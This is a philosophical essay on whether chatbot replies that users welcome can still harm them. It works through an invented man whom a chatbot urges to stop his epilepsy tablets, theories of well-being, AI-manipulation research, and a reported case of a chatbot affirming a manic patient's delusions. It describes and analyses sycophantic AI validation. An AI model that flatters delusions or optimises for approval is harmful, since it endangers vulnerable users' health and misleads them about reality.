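# When Users Welcome Harmful AI Validation: A Test of Preference-Based Standards of Interest

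## The question: can a person be harmed by a response they welcomed?

Many people now confide in chatbots built on large language models. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, cite surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to them for help with their mental health. In some conversations, chatbots have affirmed delusions, conspiracy beliefs or plans for self-harm, and many of those users welcomed it. Most observers think that such replies harmed them. But on one familiar view, a person's own preferences determine what is good for them, so a reply that the user wanted did no harm.

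In an invented case, a man with epilepsy believes that his pharmacist is swapping his tablets for something that clouds his mind. He tells a chatbot that the tablets are a different shade of white and that the pharmacist no longer meets his eye. The chatbot replies that his reasoning is careful, that the signs do point to tampering, and that it makes sense to stop taking the tablets. He thanks it, writes that nobody has taken him seriously until now, and presses the thumbs-up button. In fact, the tablets look different because the pharmacy changed its supplier, and without them he is likely to have seizures.

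### Three claims that cannot all be true

Three things seem true of this man:

- What is in a person's interest is whatever that person prefers.
- The man preferred this reply.
- The reply was against his interest.

Three claims can't all be true: the user's preferences determine his interest, he preferred the reply, and the reply damaged his interest. If the first two are true, the reply served his interest. If the last two are true, his interest depends on something besides his preferences.

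The man's preferences conflict, because he valued the answer he got but also prefers not to have seizures. This makes it harder than it seems to argue that he wasn't harmed because he asked a question and made his own decision about his own body. That argument protects him from people who think they know better, but anyone who defers to his preferences must say which one they are deferring to.

Someone else might deny that he preferred the reply in the relevant sense. Perhaps he wanted the truth about his tablets and welcomed the reply only because he believed it. Perhaps illness had left him unable to form a competent preference about this. Or perhaps weeks of agreement from the chatbot had made him want more of it. That would be a produced preference, meaning one that the interaction being assessed created or strengthened. These objections risk circularity, because without an independent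 test of a real preference, an observer can dismiss any preference they dislike.

A philosopher can also revise the standard, so that a person's interest is what they would prefer if they knew the facts and reasoned well. The man would want his tablets if he were informed, so the revised standard gives the answer most people expect. But it also moves authority from him to whoever describes his better-informed self.

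The last option is to abandon the standard and hold that health, or a true picture of one's situation, is good for a person whatever that person thinks. Someone who takes this option can still consider what people want. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill treated a voluntary choice as "evidence that what he so chooses is desirable, or at the least endurable". Even strong evidence can mislead, so someone who follows Mill can give great weight to the man's thanks and still conclude that the reply was bad for him.

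The word "harm" is also ambiguous. In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong, which violates their rights. A setback the person consented to is a harm only in the first sense. One could therefore say that the reply left the man worse off but that he has no complaint against anyone. This makes the moral question easier, but the three claims still conflict, because under a pure preference-based standard he did not suffer even a setback. It also assumes that he consented, and his thanks are weak evidence of that, since he gave them afterwards and on the basis of a false belief.

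### What hangs on the answer for AI systems

Applying rules on manipulative AI, or researching it, often requires judging what is in the user's interest. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports, defines manipulation as influence that makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's self-interest. Under her definition, whether the man was manipulated depends on whether the reply was against his interest. Other definitions leave self-interest out. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, likewise requires that the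 system conceal an objective from the user. These definitions avoid the question of interest, but they fit the man's case badly. The chatbot agreed with him openly, and nobody had a hidden objective concerning his tablets. At most, he did not know why it agreed so readily.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the method, which undermines a person's reasoning whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that damages their self-interest.

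Watching for bad methods alone probably can't replace judging a person's self-interest. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative behaviours did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical, they used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm. That proxy suits a study in which a model pushes people towards a position, but it suits the case of the man with the tablets less well, because he arrived with his belief and the reply left it in place or made it firmer.

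Counterfactual comparison looks more promising. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses a definition on which an action harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. An assessor applying this definition compares the man's life after the reply with his life without it. But the assessor needs a measure of "better off", and if that measure is the man's own approval, the life with the reply may rank higher.

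The same choice of standard affects how developers build chatbots, since they commonly train models on human feedback to favour replies that users rate highly. If a thumbs-up counts as proof of benefit, the developer records the man's conversation as a success and trains the model to give more replies like those he received. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, warns that when a system optimises for engagement or acceptance, the metrics may themselves constitute the risk. It proposes judging influence against the user's "reflective interests" instead, which again requires a theory of interest. Users can also approve of a reply because they misjudge how much it helped them. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an assistant that aims to satisfy its user may lead that user to think it more helpful than it is. The *International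 AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement reinforced harmful beliefs. But a developer who stops trusting approval must rely on some other judgement of the user's good, which the user has not chosen.

### Agreement, approval and belief

A chatbot validates a user when it affirms their belief, plan or self-image. Acknowledging the user's feelings is not validation in this sense. If a man believes his pharmacist is tampering with his medicine, a chatbot that says this must be frightening acknowledges his fear, while one that agrees about the tampering validates his belief. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so agreeing with a user who is right is validation but not sycophancy. Endorsement is any sign that the user approves of a response, such as thanks, a thumbs-up, continued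 use, or a statement that it helped.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychiatrists also ask whether the person's culture or community explains the belief. If the man is merely mistaken, a letter from the new supplier will change his mind and he will go back to his tablets. A conspiracy belief may be as resistant to evidence as a delusion, but other people usually share it and supply arguments for it, while a delusion tends to isolate the person who holds it.

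These boundaries are rough. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), Nielsen, who studies the experience of mental illness, and Osler, a philosopher, note that a belief can lack any one of the traditional marks of delusion (certainty, resistance to correction, impossibility) and still be a delusion. They add that these marks do not cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking. Chatbots blur the social boundary further. Nielsen and Osler suggest that a user may drift away from the world they share with others without feeling that they have, because the chatbot behaves like a companion who sees things as they do. They call this idea speculative, but if they are right, a user's gratitude could be sincere and give no sign that anything had gone wrong.

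Insight is a person's recognition that their experiences or beliefs may be symptoms of illness. People with an anxiety disorder often know that their worry is part of the disorder. In psychosis, which disturbs a person's grasp of shared reality, people lose this insight. A man without insight into his delusion will welcome a reply that confirms it because he already believes it, so his approval adds little evidence that the reply did him good.

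A lack of insight does not settle whether the man can decide for himself. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and clinicians assess it by how a person decides, not by whether the choice is wise. He might have capacity to manage his rent but not to decide about his tablets. Vulnerability is a raised risk of harm or undue influence, and a vulnerable person can still have capacity. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) lists loneliness, stress, mental health problems and a poor understanding of how AI works among the conditions that may draw people into heavy chatbot use or make them overrate a chatbot's authority. A lonely person who understands and weighs the facts is still making their own decision.

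### Mill's bridge and the two kinds of paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines acting paternalistically as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes that this will promote their welfare, interests or values. In the standard example, from Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires "and he does not desire to fall into the river". If the danger is only a possibility, Mill thought the official may only warn the man, because only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and people in a state of "excitement or absorption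 incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

Soft paternalism generalises this reasoning. A soft paternalist interferes only with choices that are not adequately informed or voluntary. They would hold the walker back to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, they would let him, even if it kills him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Feinberg gave soft paternalism its most influential defence. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for Feinberg, preventing harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the choice is sufficiently voluntary, and always a good reason when the choice is less than substantially voluntary.

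A related distinction is between mistakes of fact and mistakes of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism contrasts someone who jumps from a window because he expects to float with someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Some paternalists would restrain only the first person, who is mistaken about a fact, and not the second, whose mistake is at most one of value.

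The man with the tablets is mistaken about a fact, and he doesn't want seizures, just as the walker in Mill's bridge example doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill's example works because a warning would correct the walker's mistake and leave the choice to him. The man has already heard the pharmacist's explanation, and he takes it as further proof of the plot. A soft paternalist can argue that he does not know what he is doing, but would then have to keep interfering for as long as the belief lasts, which could be years. That alarms opponents of paternalism. Kantians object that overruling an adult's decision uses him as a means to his own good. Others think that being respected as an independent agent is part of what makes a life go well, so even a medically successful rescue leaves the person worse off in one way.

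*On Liberty* leaves advice, instruction and persuasion open to everyone, so a chatbot could dispute the tampering theory without infringing the man's liberty. The objection applies only to stronger measures, such as alerting a relative against his wishes. Mill argued that people may generally recommend whatever others are free to do, but he was unsure whether this holds for people who make a living from the recommendation. He gave both sides of the argument about keepers of gambling houses and declined to decide. He found sellers of alcohol an easier case. They profit from excess, but their customers also have legitimate uses for alcohol, so he opposed banning the trade but accepted restrictions on it. A company that earns more when users keep talking is more like a seller of alcohol than a keeper of a gambling house.

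### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists have called cases like these "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis". Olisaeloka and colleagues use the term as a provisional label for delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify during sustained chatbot use, and they note that it is not a diagnosis. They add that the available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought, which are also typical of psychotic illness.

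Nielsen and Osler first object that the term is too broad. One published definition covers the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use, which would include an anxious person's insomnia. Grouping cases by their subject matter does not help, because the same belief (that the neighbours are spying, for instance) can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. They also doubt that the phenomenon is new. An account from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Finally, they warn that users who fear the stigma of the label may hide their experiences from the relatives and clinicians best placed to help.

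Researchers disagree most about causation. People who are already becoming ill may seek out long conversations with a chatbot, so heavy use could be a symptom, a cause or both. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, there should be many more clinical cases, given the enormous number of users. But they also say that systematic research is missing, which limits the force of their argument. Diel and colleagues found only 7 articles on the subject among the 119 in their review, and they caution that case reports and untested allegations in lawsuits do not represent users in general or establish a cause.

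Nielsen and Osler grant one reason to keep the term, which is that it draws public attention to companies' design choices while there is little regulation. But it has a serious drawback for judging a user's interest, because psychosis implies a loss of insight. Anyone who applies the word to every user who welcomed a harmful reply has already decided that those users' endorsement counts for little. Yet some of these users may hold a strange belief that a chatbot encouraged and otherwise share everyone else's sense of reality.

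## What theories of interest say about a welcomed falsehood

The man who thanked the chatbot for agreeing about his tablets may have welcomed its reply for any of three reasons. He may have believed it. He may have wanted to hear it, true or not, because it was a relief to have somebody on his side. Or the conversation itself may have made him want to hear it. These reasons can mix, and a person can drift from one to another, but some challenge the idea that preferences determine interests much more than others do.

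Suppose the invented case runs from March to August. In March the man takes his tablets, has no seizures and dislikes flattery. In April he grows suspicious, and the chatbot agrees with him. For the next sixty days he takes no tablets and talks to the chatbot every evening, and he has seizures on five of those days. In June his sister persuades him to see a neurologist and restart treatment. By August the suspicion has gone, and he rereads the conversations and wishes they had never happened. Not all real patients look back this way, but a clear case makes the theories easier to tell apart.

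Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divides theories of self-interest into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is whatever would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Preference-based standards fall under desire-fulfilment theories, which differ in which desires they count.

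### When he welcomes the reply because he believes it

The simplest desire theory counts the desires a person actually has. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) describes a version in which every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person and every frustrated desire is bad in itself. The amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the desire, and the value of a life is the sum of these amounts. The sum includes only basic desires, meaning desires for a thing for its own sake, so someone who turns on a CD player to hear a band benefits from hearing the music but not from turning on the player. The person must also still want the thing while he is getting it.

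Suppose that in April the man wanted the chatbot's opinion only to find out whether his tablets were safe. On this theory he gained nothing by getting it, because his basic desires were to stay well and not to be mistaken about his medicine, and a wrong opinion served neither. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, expressed doubts about counting only basic desires. A father who badly wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to gain something when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they lead to. If that is right, the man may have gained a little from hearing the answer he hoped for.

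The reply could have given him a small gain and still been against his interest. Heathwood defends the theory mainly by distinguishing what is bad in itself from what is bad all things considered. For example, a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good in itself, but he then falls ill, and his life contains more frustration than if he had stayed thirsty for a while. Similarly, the man with the tablets may have enjoyed an evening of being taken seriously and then had seizures as a result. So even a theory that counts only actual desires can imply that a welcome reply was against his interest, provided that "whatever he prefers" covers all his desires over time and not just his desire for that reply.

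On Heathwood's account, the only thing wrong with the man's desire was what followed from satisfying it. Other theorists think the desire lacked authority from the start because it rested on a mistake. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In March and August the man's manifest and true preferences agree. In May his manifest preference is to leave the tablets in the drawer, but his true preference is to take them. Harsanyi's condition about state of mind matters here because information alone has not changed the man's mind.

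Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy, resentment or malice, when adding up social utility. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi thought that satisfying these preferences did not benefit the person who had them. The question would arise if the man also wanted the chatbot to share his resentment of the pharmacist.

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned the test into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that the person draws on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and repeatedly and vividly brings each relevant piece of information to mind. The process is meant to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells him what he ought to want. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it cannot survive alongside "clear and repeated judgments about established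 facts" (quoted in Murphy, 1999). The man's wish to stop his tablets would not survive this process, though a wish to hear that he is clever might.

Brandt's procedure shows what the man would want once he was no longer afraid, which is a poor guide to what a frightened man should hear. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, and in related work, avoided this problem by making the informed person an adviser to the actual one. In the formula that Loeb (1995) quotes, an individual's good is what "he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. For a choice between two things, the formula becomes:

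*x is better than y for S if a fully informed S, reasoning without error, would want the actual S to have x rather than y.*

The informed man knows about the supplier, how frightened his actual self is, and how badly he takes contradiction. He might therefore want the chatbot to acknowledge the fear and urge him to ring his neurologist that day, and he would certainly prefer this to a reply that praised the tampering theory. Rosati (1995), who calls theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts, notes that they need refinement because a person might want herself to want things that are not part of her own good. The informed man might, for example, want his actual self to visit his sister purely for her sake. Once the theory counts only what he wants for his own sake, it gives a clear answer about the tablets. His thanks are not a counterexample to an informed-preference standard, because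 he was thanking the chatbot for telling him the truth, which it had not done.

### Whose preference is an informed preference?

The man at the river learns one fact and otherwise stays the same. A delusion cannot be corrected so cleanly. If a theorist gives the man with the tablets all the facts but leaves his delusion in place, he will not believe them, so he will not be informed. If the theorist removes the delusion, the informed man will think the tablets are safe, but he will differ from the man in May in exactly the respect that is in dispute. The man in May can fairly ask why the informed man's opinion should count as his own.

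In this case there is a good answer. The man held the informed view in March, and even in May he does not want to have seizures. The adviser needs to differ from him on only one matter of fact and can share all his current values. The preference for the tablets is then the man's own preference to stay well, combined with a true belief.

That answer fails when a delusion supplies values as well as facts. Suppose the man comes to believe that God chose him to expose the tampering, and this mission gives him a purpose he lacked in March. An informed adviser knows there is nothing to expose, so he cannot share the purpose. He might want his actual self to find another one, but the man in May wants this one. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Railton wrote that a person's good must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". In August the man finds the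 tablets compelling and the mission embarrassing, the reverse of how he feels in May. Railton's requirement leaves open whether the man in May or the man in August has to feel the attraction. If the belief has lasted twenty years, there may be no recent period without the delusion to appeal to.

The philosopher David Sobel raised the difficulty that an adviser needs to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly, but some experiences exclude others. Nobody can know how it feels to be certain of a plot and then find an ally without being certain of the plot, and an adviser who is certain of it is no longer informed. He could live each life in turn and compare his memories, but once the conviction has gone, he may not remember accurately how it felt. A defender can reply that choosing between two possible answers on one April evening does not require inside knowledge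 of every life the man might lead. People who have recovered from a frightening mistake often remember enough of it to advise someone else.

Rosati objects that a person's fully informed self may lack authority over him. Full information would change his temperament and concerns as well as his beliefs, and if he didn't recognise or respect the resulting adviser, it would be unclear why that adviser's wishes should bind him. The obvious fix is to give the adviser only the facts relevant to the choice, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant. For a man in the middle of a delusion, that will be a doctor, a relative or a company.

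The wording of Railton's formula suggests a more modest use for it. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) restates the theory as the claim that something is good for a person if his idealised self wants him to *desire* it. In May it would be unreasonable for the man to desire tablets that he believes someone has tampered with, and a sensible adviser would not ask him to. The adviser would want him to desire a second opinion from someone he still trusts, which makes sense even if the plot is real. Such advice avoids much of the difficulty because the deluded man and the informed man can both accept it.

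### Wanting to hear it even if it is false

Informed-preference theories do not always favour the truth. Suppose that in March, before any suspicion about tablets, the man asks the chatbot whether his late wife had forgiven him for an old quarrel. It tells him that she surely had, but she had told a friend that she never would. The man has always said that on this one subject he would rather be comforted than know the truth. His informed self knows what the wife told her friend and may still want the actual man to go on believing that she forgave him. If so, the false reply is better for him than the true one by Railton's formula.

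Preference-Hedonism, as Parfit describes it, counts only preferences about features of a person's life that he can detect by introspection. A deception that the widower never discovers doesn't affect whether these preferences are fulfilled, so it cannot be bad for him. Parfit contrasts this view with the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's preferences about his own life. On that theory, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when people deceive him, even if he never finds out. But the widower has no such wish about the quarrel, so the comforting reply may be good for him on the Success Theory too.

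*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter condition, on which a satisfied desire benefits a person only while he is aware that it is satisfied, which includes being aware that what he wanted is the case. The widower wanted his wife's forgiveness and cannot be aware of forgiveness that never happened, so he gets no benefit from that desire, even though he is content. If he wanted the comfort instead, he has it and knows that he has it.

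On an objective list theory, the falsehood can be bad for the man with the tablets whatever he wants. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge and rational activity, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. A theorist who accepts this list can say that the reply about tampering was bad for the man even on the evenings when nothing else went wrong. A hedonist would say that those evenings were good for him and that only the seizures were bad.

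Preference-Hedonism can partly account for the value some people place on clear thinking. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being euphoric and confused, and a Preference-Hedonist can agree that the clearer state was better for him. The man with the tablets has a similar preference in March, but in May he believes he is thinking more clearly than ever. He cannot tell from his own experience whether this clarity is real, so his preference for it does not protect him.

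The objective list theory also has a problem, because it may imply that something is good for a man who feels no attraction to it at all. Parfit suggests a combined view, on which what is good for people is to have things such as knowledge, rational activity and love while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them, or getting what one wants when it is not one of these things, may have little or no value. If this is right, the chatbot's agreement was worth little to the man, however much he wanted it. But a correction that he hated and rejected was also worth little to him, except insofar as it helped his health or led him to want the truth later.

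Some philosophers argue that a false belief can benefit its holder in a way that no truer belief could. Lisa Bortolotti calls an irrational belief epistemically innocent if it brings a significant epistemic benefit that a less irrational belief would not, either because none is available or because the available ones would not help in the same way. An epistemic benefit improves the person's ability to gain things such as knowledge or understanding. A delusion might explain a baffling experience, for instance, or lower a person's anxiety enough for them to think and deal with other people. Bortolotti says a less irrational belief can be unavailable because the person is cognitively unable to reach it, because adopting it would be seriously distressing, or because it rests on an explanation that strikes them as alien.

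Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, applies these conditions to people who believe that a chatbot is conscious. A bereaved or isolated user may hold this belief against all evidence and yet depend on it, because feeling that someone understands them keeps them telling their own story and keeps their sense of self intact. Peters thinks such a belief can be innocent. The belief is not innocent in a user who could easily see friends but finds a "conscious" chatbot more entertaining, because the truth is available to him and merely inconvenient. Peters also cites research in which companion chatbots eased loneliness and users who rated them as more conscious viewed them more positively. This is weak evidence that the false belief causes the benefits, and Peters concedes that users may not always need the belief to get them. Companion chatbots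 also made some users less motivated to see other people.

The tampering theory might count as innocent in April. It ends a frightening uncertainty, and the ordinary explanation, a new supplier, strikes the man as absurd. But innocence concerns whether he deserves blame for a belief, and a blameless belief can still ruin his health. Peters stresses that the harms of delusions may vastly outweigh their epistemic benefits. The man's innocence also doesn't extend to the chatbot's reply. Its agreement each evening makes the ordinary explanation seem more alien to him, so the chatbot helps create the condition that excuses him. Peters argues similarly that the harder companies work to make chatbots seem conscious, the more users will be innocent and the more responsibility the developers will bear.

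### When the conversation produced the wish

By the end of the sixty days, the man opens the chatbot to hear it agree with him, no longer to find anything out. He wants its agreement because it has agreed with him so often. Parfit invented a case that isolates this kind of desire. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Waiting more than an hour would cause you great pain, but you have ample supplies and never wait. You would have preferred not to become an addict and always regret it, though much less strongly than you want each injection. A theory that adds up all your desires implies, implausibly in Parfit's view, that the person who injected you made your life better by giving you a strong desire every morning that you then satisfy.

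The same kind of sum can favour the man's sixty days with the chatbot. The table below uses only invented intensities and assumes that without the chatbot's agreement he would have dropped his suspicion at once, kept taking his tablets and spent his evenings on small pleasures.

| Desire (invented intensity per day) | The chatbot agrees | The chatbot does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| To hear the chatbot agree (3) | 60 × 3 = +180 | The desire never forms: 0 |
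| To have an ordinary evening (1) | He no longer wants one: 0 | 60 × 1 = +60 |
| To be well (1, rising to 10 on a day with a seizure) | 55 × 1 − 5 × 10 = +5 | 60 × 1 = +60 |
| Total | +185 | +120 |

On a total-satisfaction view, the agreement was better for the man by 65 points. Parfit prefers a global view, which counts only preferences about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. In March the man would have refused a spring like this one, and in August he wishes it had gone differently, so on the global view the agreement was bad for him. This view does not count his desire for each evening's conversation separately, because he already took those evenings into account when he formed his view of the whole.

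Adding one weak desire can also reverse the result. Suppose the man wants not to be mistaken about his tablets, with an intensity of only 1 a day. This desire goes unmet for sixty days if the chatbot agrees with him, and is met for sixty days if it doesn't. The totals become 125 with the agreement and 180 without it, so the agreement now comes out worse. A Success Theorist would include this desire. A Preference-Hedonist would leave it out, because the man does not notice his mistake. The two could therefore disagree about whether the chatbot's agreement did him good, even if they accepted the same facts about what happened to him that spring.

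Parfit uses pain to show that the total view cannot be rescued by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state. He would also rather not have this want, because he would not be in pain if he did not dislike the state. If the theory ignores this want, it implies that the pain is not bad for him.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a more selective filter, which he called laundering preferences. He was concerned with how a society should count its members' preferences, and he argued that respect for people's preferences can itself be a reason to set some of them aside. One such reason is a person's preferences about his own preferences. If the man had told his sister in March that nobody should humour him when he became suspicious, she could discount his thanks in May on his own authority. Most people leave no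 such instruction, so whoever runs the filter has to guess what the person would have said. Someone who dislikes chatbots will tend to guess that the person would have wanted his thanks discounted.

Heathwood accepts more of the total view's conclusion than Parfit does. He distinguishes behavioural desire, which is a disposition to act so as to get something, from genuine attraction, which requires that the thing appeal to the person. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who has an unexplained disposition to turn on every radio he sees and gets nothing out of it. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably like this man, and that satisfying a merely behavioural desire benefits nobody. But if the drug does appeal to the addict each morning and has no bad effects, Heathwood says that whoever introduced him to it benefited him, as people benefit a friend by introducing him to a new food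 or hobby.

Heathwood took the same view in 2005 of a gadget bought from a late-night television advert. Often the buyer loses interest as soon as it arrives, so he gains nothing because he no longer wants it. Sometimes he can't afford it, so the purchase is bad for him all things considered. But if he is simply glad to have it, he is better off, and Heathwood denies that a desire is defective just because its origin is objectionable. He also doubts that calling a desire inauthentic adds anything, since he can only take this to mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Heathwood was defending the theory against only one objection. He thinks it is probably false on other grounds, because it counts desires about remote matters, such as the recovery of a stranger one met once on a train.

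On this reasoning, the relevant facts about the man with the tablets are the seizures, the lost evenings and whether he looks forward to the conversations or merely cannot stop. If he enjoys them and loses nothing by having them, Heathwood's theory gives no reason to object. Many people will still think something is wrong when a product creates a wish and then satisfies it, but to defend that view they need a reason to care where a preference came from.

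Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences offers one. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought that when a person's preferences shrink to fit his options without his noticing or controlling it, they are a poor measure of how well those options serve him. He distinguished them from preferences that someone deliberately cultivates, such as learning to enjoy what he can afford. By May the man has quarrelled with his pharmacist and stopped answering his sister. If he now says that he never much liked company and that the chatbot is better, he may be in the fox's position. The drug case is different because the addict gains a new desire and the means to satisfy it, whereas the fox loses a desire he cannot satisfy. A chatbot could do both to the same person, giving him a taste for agreement while his other friendships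 lapse. How a preference formed still does not settle by itself what is good for him, since people also come to love their spouses and their work through processes they never noticed.

The global view faces a harder problem if a conversation changes a person's view of his whole life. The addict opposes his addiction before and after it begins, whereas a user might come to approve of everything that happened. Parfit discusses a milder case in which he stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but would never have regretted going to a party either. So a lack of regret does not show that he chose the better evening. Parfit instead compares how strong his preferences would have been in each case. If he would have been very glad of the play and only mildly glad of the party, the play gave him a better evening.

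This answer allows that a person can be glad of his life throughout and still have missed a better one. It also has an awkward result for produced preferences. If the man never recovers, he may be intensely glad of the sixty days, whereas he would have been only mildly pleased with an ordinary spring. The life with the chatbot then counts as better if we compare how glad he would be of each, unless a theorist restores a condition about information. Even that condition may not be enough. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* points out that a fully informed person can also change his basic preferences over time.

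### Judging an episode from its end

If a person's preferences change during an episode, a theory can treat their judgement at one chosen moment as decisive. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule of this kind for AI systems. They model a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to the system. D(τ; θ_T) measures the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of an interaction, τ, looking back from its end, time T, with the preferences they have then, θ_T. It is high if they would judge that some readily available alternative would have been better. Under the paper's "reflective endorsement constraint", a system may follow a policy only if D stays within a fixed tolerance.

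For the man with the tablets, the test's result depends on T. The system passes if the interaction ends in May, when he is grateful and D is low, but fails if it ends in August. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer window. They offer the constraint as a sketch and leave open how to measure D.

On its own, the constraint can also be met by a system that produces the preferences itself, for example by leaving the man delighted with his spring. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with others. Their bounded influence constraint compares a person's preferences with those he would have had under some baseline, and limits how large the difference can get and how quickly. Their epistemic integrity constraint requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase. The April reply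 violates this second constraint if it made the man surer of the tampering, however he later feels about the reply, but not if it left his belief unchanged.

The weak point of the limit on influence is its baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no system. They add that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. The man was already suspicious when he opened the chatbot, so a system that talked him out of his suspicion would have changed him more than one that left him alone.

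A designer might try to avoid choosing a moment or a baseline by requiring a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion of this kind. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so in practice the criterion would often recommend it. In the man's case, both replies fail, because in May he would reject a reply that disputed the plot and in August he rejects the reply that affirmed it. Inaction passes, but it leaves him frightened and without an answer, with his tablets still in the drawer.

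## Reported cases from clinicians, families and lawsuits

An invented case can specify everything about a user, including what he will later think of his conversations with a chatbot. Published accounts of real users often leave out the information a preference-based standard most needs, such as how the user showed approval during the conversations and what they thought of them later. Doctors concentrate on symptoms and treatment, relatives mostly saw how the user behaved but not the conversations, and lawyers choose the messages that help their client. These accounts rarely mention a thumbs-up or thanks. The signs of endorsement they do report are mostly long hours of use, affectionate names for the chatbot, and a readiness to act on its advice.

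### A man who turned down medication

The fullest account comes from a London hospital. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, whose partner and friend brought him to the emergency department. About a week earlier, he had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain was now rewired and perfect, and that scientists should study it because it had some link with AI. Doctors diagnosed mania (abnormally raised mood and energy) with delusions, and attributed it to the drugs.

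He had spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT, and he later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that starts after the drug use and ends with him in the emergency department, waiting for the hospital to detain him. He first asked about magic mushrooms, then about leaving his job for a career in music, and then about whether he had "completed life" and created a parallel universe. The chatbot affirmed the belief about himself that lay behind his plans, telling him that he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and might be at the frontier of human consciousness. It accepted the parallel universe only as a metaphor for a change in his perception. It also told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

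Near the end he asked what mania was. The chatbot explained that people with mania usually lose insight, then treated his question as a sign that he still had it: "But you're here, checking in, wanting care." His doctors found that he had little insight beyond knowing that he couldn't sleep. When he asked why he was in hospital, the chatbot replied that other people could easily mistake an experience as intense as his for a mental health crisis. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were correct for his situation.

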